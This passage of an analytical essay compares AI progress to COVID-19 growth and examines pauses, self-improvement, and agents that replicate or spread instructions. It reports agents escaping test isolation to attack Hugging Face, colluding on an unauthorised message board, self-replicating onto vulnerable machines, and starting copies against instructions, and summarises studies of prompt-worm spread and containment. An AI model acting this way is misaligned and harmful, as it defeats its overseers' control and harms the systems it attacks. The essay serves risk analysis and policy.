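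A better reply is that the inertia that protects jobs mostly slows the defence against cyberattacks. Altman expects AI to become extremely good at finding security flaws, and he worries about power plants running software that nobody has understood for 20 years. A few attackers can adopt a new model the day they get it, while a plant's owner may take years to replace its systems.

### The growth comes from companies that can stop

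An outbreak grows by itself unless somebody intervenes, whereas AI time horizons grow because companies spend more on computing power and find better ways to use it. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blog post that takes up MacAskill's analogy, estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency are each improving more than threefold a year. If companies stopped this spending and research, most of the growth would stop too. Shumer writes that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future. This fits poorly with his comparison to February 2020, when no such small group was driving the spread of the virus.

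The events of 2026 showed that AI companies can halt work. In July, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during similar tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

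These pauses count against the analogy, but only to a limited extent. At a four-month doubling time, a company that makes no progress for two weeks loses about 8% of growth. No pause covered the whole industry, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. Each pause also came after the company had seen harm or a near miss, which is how most governments behaved in March 2020. Altman expects capable open-source models soon, and their users wouldn't have to stop when OpenAI does.

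Still, a government can slow some kinds of AI work and not others, whereas it could not have limited the spread of the virus to young people. One way to slow down, according to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is to halt particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. A government could ask for that without restricting medical AI, for example.

### A pause doesn't undo anything

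Suppression can shrink an outbreak, but an AI company that stops training doesn't make its existing models less capable. Infections in England fell by about 4% a day during the first lockdown, so the country could eventually return to an earlier level of infections, although a week's delay added about 34 days to the time this took.

A two-week circuit breaker could set the epidemic back by four weeks, because infections fell while it lasted. Pausing AI development for two weeks delays progress by two weeks at most, and by less if the company keeps buying chips and developing ideas in the meantime, because it can catch up afterwards.

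This weakens the case for starting an AI pause a week sooner. A late pause doesn't have to last longer, as a late lockdown does, because a pause wouldn't reduce capability anyway. But the effects of a late start are permanent. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and no later restriction will recover them.

Stopping therefore helps mainly if people use the time. At the OpenAI event, Altman proposed giving trusted defenders access to new models first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers do. Fixing a flaw is more like vaccination than lockdown, because the fix lasts. He also thinks companies like his have a time advantage over attackers as long as they stay at the frontier. That is plausible, but OpenAI wants to keep building, so it has an interest in making this argument.

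### Growth could end for other reasons

An epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect, but nobody knows where the limit is for AI. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a computational neuroscientist, argues that AI will soon run into limits of computing power, algorithms and data, which would leave more time to adapt. Even *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is less robust for AI than it was for COVID.

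According to the same blog post, a quantity that doubles twice a year grows a million-fold in a decade. At that rate, a task length of 16 hours would grow to about 16 million hours, or 8,000 years of full-time work. The measure would become meaningless long before then. The extrapolation is most useful over a year or two, which is also the period that matters most for policy today.

Exponential growth can do harm before it reaches a limit. Immunity would eventually have stopped the virus, but only after more than half the population had caught it. Predictions of an imminent limit to AI have also fared badly so far, since METR measured faster growth after 2024. But extrapolation can fail too. The exponential projection of intensive care admissions in Lombardy was far too high, partly because people had changed their behaviour. AI forecasts can fail for the same reason, as the pauses suggest,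 so it is reasonable to take the trend seriously without relying on it for exact dates.

### Acting before the danger is clear

By mid-March 2020, European governments could see in Lombardy what they were trying to prevent. They also knew that keeping people apart would slow the virus, even if they got other things wrong. Governments have no comparable example of the harm they should prevent from AI. People disagree about whether to worry most about jobs, cyberattacks, engineered viruses or systems that escape human control, and a measure against one may do nothing about another. A badly aimed law could do lasting harm and be hard to repeal.

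Waiting for more evidence is much easier to justify with AI than it was in the pandemic. In March 2020 the outbreak nearly quadrupled in a week, and waiting that week brought little new evidence because the figures lagged. An AI time horizon grows by about 19% in a month, and researchers can learn a good deal about a model by testing it for that long. Chilson and Frazier reply to Shumer in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (2026). They accept that AI can do long and complex tasks at record speed, but they call his tone and conclusions irresponsible. Judged only by these growth rates, their criticism of his tone is reasonable.

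Krakovna's post suggests that much of what governments failed to do in early 2020 did not require certainty. Masks and testing capacity would have been useful in almost any respiratory epidemic, and they cost very little compared with a lockdown. The AI equivalents include ideas from OpenAI's event, such as an aviation-style incident database where companies would report near misses, and systems to detect new pathogens. Both would be worth having even if the time horizon stopped growing tomorrow. So the comparison supports early preparation much more strongly than early restrictions.

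It is less clear that warnings would prompt even that. A later comment under Krakovna's post notes that Britain hesitated over the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, although everyone knew by then that timely lockdowns worked better. The comment also suggests that governments generally reacted faster to the later Omicron variant. Institutions may therefore improve with practice, at least for dangers that resemble the last one. AI accidents could provide that practice if they are small.

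### If AI speeds up its own development

The comparison would be much stronger if AI did the research that improves AI, because capability would then cause more capability, as infections cause more infections. Suppose one extra month of progress speeds up research enough to bring another half a month, which brings another quarter, and so on, for a total of two months. This loop dies out, like an outbreak with an R of 0.5. If each month brought more than one further month, the loop would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, find that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

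AI already does some of the work of AI research. At the OpenAI event, the company's researchers were said to have gone in a few months from writing most of their own code to having AI write most of it. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The results were less impressive in an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), which gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

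AI could do a large share of AI research and still speed up progress only modestly. If it did 26% of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, progress would be 1.35 times as fast. The doubling time would fall from four months to three, and growth during a week's delay would rise from 4% to 5.5%. To double every 3.6 days, as infections did in England, AI would have to progress 34 times as fast as it does now, which means cutting research time by 97%. That would be very difficult, because training runs and experiments take time however clever the researcher is.

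Delay could become harmful well before that. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If it took five, as much progress would happen during one week of delay as during 20 weeks at the ordinary pace. They expect governments to face decisions that are "hard-to-reverse, in rapid succession", including decisions about new weapons of mass destruction.

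### Harm that can't be undone

Delay can be dangerous even if growth is slow, because some harm is irreversible. A model that can do nine tenths of the work of designing a biological weapon may be nearly useless to a terrorist, and the next model may be able to do all of it. A 4% increase in capability usually makes no difference, but it can be enough to make a model dangerous, much as 20 extra cases can overwhelm a team of contact tracers.

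Suppose that such a threshold will arrive at some point in the next two years and that every week is equally likely. Delaying a safeguard by a week then raises the chance of being too late by about one percentage point, and delaying it by six months raises the chance by 25 points. This penalty grows linearly with delay, whereas the penalty in March 2020 grew exponentially. Even one percentage point could justify acting now if the harm is large enough and permanent. However, this argument assumes that the threshold exists, and no growth curve can show where it is. AI agents that copy themselves from machine to machine would be a closer match to the virus, because the harm itself could then multiply.

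## AI agents that spread from machine to machine

If an AI agent could copy itself onto other computers, and its copies could do the same, the March 2020 calculations of how delay increases the size of an outbreak would apply directly. R would be the average number of new copies each copy makes. Researchers have begun to measure parts of this process, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

Reports about spreading AI often combine three different things. A model may copy itself to a new machine, which requires spare hardware. An instruction may pass between agents already running, which requires only contact between them. Or many agents may join the same activity, which can happen without anything passing between them.

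### Copying to new machines

To copy itself without help, an agent has to obtain computing power, get hold of the model's weights, start a copy and keep it running. RepliBench, a set of 86 tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers these four abilities. The first five models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they passed many of the individual tests. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up a copy that would last.

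Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says these abilities are improving only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing power. It had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

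A score of 60% on separate tasks also overstates the chance of completing the whole process. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process on a network of vulnerable machines. Of two Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, one copied itself in 6% to 19% of attempts and the other in 33%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they were copying Qwen's weights, not their own. The older Opus 4 and GPT-5 succeeded in 6% and 0% of attempts.

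A successful copy could repeat the process, but the 81% figure can't be used to project growth because the new copy runs Qwen and would probably succeed only at Qwen's rate.

R is the success rate multiplied by the average number of attempts a copy makes before it stops running. R exceeds 1 only if a copy makes more than about three attempts at a 33% success rate, or about 17 at 6%. Nobody has measured the success rate or the number of attempts on the open internet, where many machines are better defended than those in the test.

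An agent might also make copies that nobody asked for. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 21 models keep an online service running on a test cluster, with ten trials per setting. Starting extra copies was a legitimate way to handle heavy traffic, but more than half of the models tended to start too many. In one setting, a Qwen model started 66 copies in total and exceeded the required number in every trial. Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 in the same setting and never exceeded the required number.

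When the instructions forbade using the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 20% of trials, down from 90%. Another Qwen model still did so in 90%. These results are evidence of poor restraint but not of an ability to escape, because all the copies stayed inside a cluster the agents had permission to manage.

### Instructions that pass between agents

A harmful instruction can spread between agents without anyone copying a model. An agent is "infected" in this sense if it adopts the instruction and passes it on.

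The most direct measurements of R come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which simulates groups of 30 people who each have an AI assistant and share documents with one another. Each of the 12 runs began with three documents containing an infectious instruction, which eventually reached 60% to 100% of the assistants, depending on the model and the run.

Assistants infected early passed the instruction to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. The highest average would be about 1.4 without one assistant that infected 19 others. Spread was uneven, as with COVID-19. About 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Checking the most widely shared documents could therefore prevent much of the spread.

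The median generation interval was 10 simulation steps, which mostly reflects how often the schedule gave each assistant something to do. At the average early R of 1.66, infections would double about every 14 steps. That is 14 hours if a step represents an hour and two weeks if it represents a day, so the simulation can't show how fast such an outbreak would grow in real time.

Total infections grew roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two steps. According to the study, this was because assistants came across infected documents only occasionally and few uninfected assistants soon remained. Going from three infected assistants to 30 also takes only 3.3 doublings, which leaves little room for exponential growth to appear. In a network of millions, the same R could produce exponential growth for much longer.

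Some models are also hard to infect. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied how ideas spread through messages in teams of six coding agents. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, the most advanced models mostly resisted them, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost totally immune. The paper calls the risk "real but currently limited". A warning is very easy to add, but one that works against persuasion may not stop instructions that reach an agent in other ways.

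### Cleaning up infected agents

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) projected in *AgentWorm* what would happen if operators regularly found and cleaned infected agents. In their tests, 40% to 84% of attempts to infect another agent succeeded, depending on the model. They assumed a population of 40,000 agents, each meeting five others per cycle, so each infected agent would infect 2.0 to 4.2 others per cycle.

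The number called R0 here counts only the infections an agent causes in one cycle. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, an agent stays infected for about 20 cycles and can infect many more. In the projection, 95% to 97% of agents are infected in the long run at that cleaning rate, compared with 37% to 58% if operators clean 50% per cycle.

| | Simulation of shared documents | Projection for 40,000 agents |
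|---|---|---|
| New infections per infected agent | 1.3 to 2.1 early on, measured in the simulation | 2.0 to 4.2 per cycle, from measured success and assumed contacts |
| Generation interval | 10 steps, set mainly by the schedule | No clock time given for a cycle |
| Unevenness of spread | 20% of infected agents caused 69% of transmissions, measured | None, since all agents have equal contacts |
| Clean-up | None | 5% or 50% per cycle, assumed |

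The researchers conclude that frequent cleaning alone can't prevent a large outbreak, though this depends on their assumptions about contacts. By their equations, operators would have to clean more than 67% to 81% of infected agents per cycle to end the infection, but only 50% if each agent met just one other per cycle. *Cowpox* (2025) models agents that infect one partner at a time, and in its model an infection persists only if the chance of passing it on in a round is more than twice the chance of recovering. With a 63% chance of passing it on, the average in the *AgentWorm* tests, cleaning about a third of infected agents per round would end the infection.

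The projection also assumes that a cleaned agent can catch the same infection again immediately. In the document simulation, resetting an assistant's memory would not end an outbreak, because infected documents stay in circulation and can reinfect the assistant. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 steps. A fix that prevents reinfection would help far more than cleaning. In *AgentWorm*, isolating agents from the rest of the computer reduced the success rate to zero.

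### Joining the attack on Hugging Face

The largest real incident so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack came out of a hacking test for which OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated. One agent set up an unauthorised message board on the evening of 8 July. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

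OpenAI launched all of these agents, so the increase from one to 50 isn't evidence of replication, even though almost six doublings looks like a very fast outbreak. Numbers on the board also rose when OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the growth partly reflects the company's launch schedule. Many runs ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why, so the later fall in activity can't be used to estimate how well containment worked.

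It isn't clear how much the agents recruited one another. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat, so some may have found the board on their own. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the pattern of arrivals doesn't show whether the agents found it independently or communicated through a hidden channel.

The researchers' experiments suggest that joining can still be dangerous, because an agent that would almost never start an attack may readily join one. Across 20 test scenarios, agents did something prohibited in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. When they took over work in which another agent had already begun to misbehave, they continued the misbehaviour in 40% to 95% of cases. The researchers supplied the initial misbehaviour themselves and observed no outbreak, and they say R0 has to be estimated separately for each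 group of agents.

### A population that has to be large enough

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, published a model in October that covers both copying and recruitment. Agents work together to gain access to more computing power, and larger groups are more likely to succeed. If N is the number of agents, the population changes according to

τ dN/dt = N × [κ p(N) − μ]

Here τ is how long an attempt takes, p(N) is the chance that it succeeds, and κ is the number of agents a success adds for each existing agent. μ is the share of agents lost during an attempt, for example when someone shuts them down or they use up their computing budget. The population grows only when p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

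Agents that cooperate succeed more often as their numbers rise, so their population grows only above a minimum size. If they worked alone, size wouldn't affect whether the population grew. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to replace their losses. The chance of failure falls by about 2.4% each time the population doubles, so the success rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents. A company that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that 1,000 would be safe.

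Responding a week sooner in the pandemic made the whole wave smaller by a fixed proportion, but in this model an early response can end the growth without catching every agent. At 600 agents, shutting down a quarter would bring the population below the minimum, and it would then shrink by itself. At 6,000, the same result would require shutting down more than 92%.

Growth is slow at first once the population crosses the minimum. If a success doubles the population, a group of 926 agents, twice the minimum, would grow by only about 2% per attempt. Growth speeds up as the group gets larger, so a defender who was counting the agents would have some time to respond, but less with each doubling.

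The minimum is very sensitive to the assumptions. Increasing the loss rate by a tenth raises the minimum from 463 to about 950, while increasing the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 12% lowers it to about 240. Faster shutdown could therefore be very effective, but a better model could quickly cancel the gain.

These numbers are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any current population is near a minimum. Their model also leaves out hardware shortages and the possibility that a large group is easier to detect, both of which would slow growth. Still, OpenAI's published tests of agents working together on cybersecurity stop at 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually and measuring how ability grows with it, which seems sensible even if their equations are wrong.

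### What a day's delay would do

Software could pass through many generations while a government was arranging its first meeting. Suppose each infected agent infects two others and every generation interval has the same length, so infections double once per interval:

| Generation interval | Doublings in one day | Time from one infected agent to 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 144 | 2.5 hours |
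| 1 hour | 24 | 15 hours |
| 8 hours | 3 | 5 days |
| 5.2 days, as for COVID-19 in Spain | 0.2 | 80 days |

The intervals for agents are assumptions, and there wouldn't be enough agents or machines for 144 doublings. At that speed, nearly all the benefit of acting early comes in the first two hours. About 500 agents would be infected after an hour and a half, and most of the 40,000 an hour later. Delay beyond that point would add few infections, though the infected agents could keep doing harm. A committee couldn't decide in time, so the response would have to be automatic or agreed in advance.

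A short generation interval makes an outbreak grow quickly only if R is above 1. If each copy makes two attempts to spread before someone shuts it down, and a third of attempts succeed, R is 0.67. With a ten-minute generation interval, 1,000 copies would dwindle to fewer than one in about three hours. Preventing one more attempt per copy can do more to contain an outbreak than reacting an hour sooner.

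Defenders also have options that nobody had against the virus. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop every copy there at once. This would have worked on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but no company can recall copies of an open model such as Qwen. Patches would also help, but only as fast as owners install them.

A shortage of suitable hardware would also limit copying. The Qwen model that succeeded in 33% of attempts ran on one A100, a data-centre chip that most homes and offices don't have. An instruction passed between existing agents needs no extra chips, so hardware would do little to slow it, but the instruction could spread only through agents that have contact with one another.

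Even central shutdown works only once somebody notices the problem. *Share-Borne AI Virus* points out that OpenAI's agents operated inside Hugging Face's systems for days before anyone detected them. Those agents weren't multiplying, but a population of agents that doubled every eight hours would grow about 500-fold in three days.
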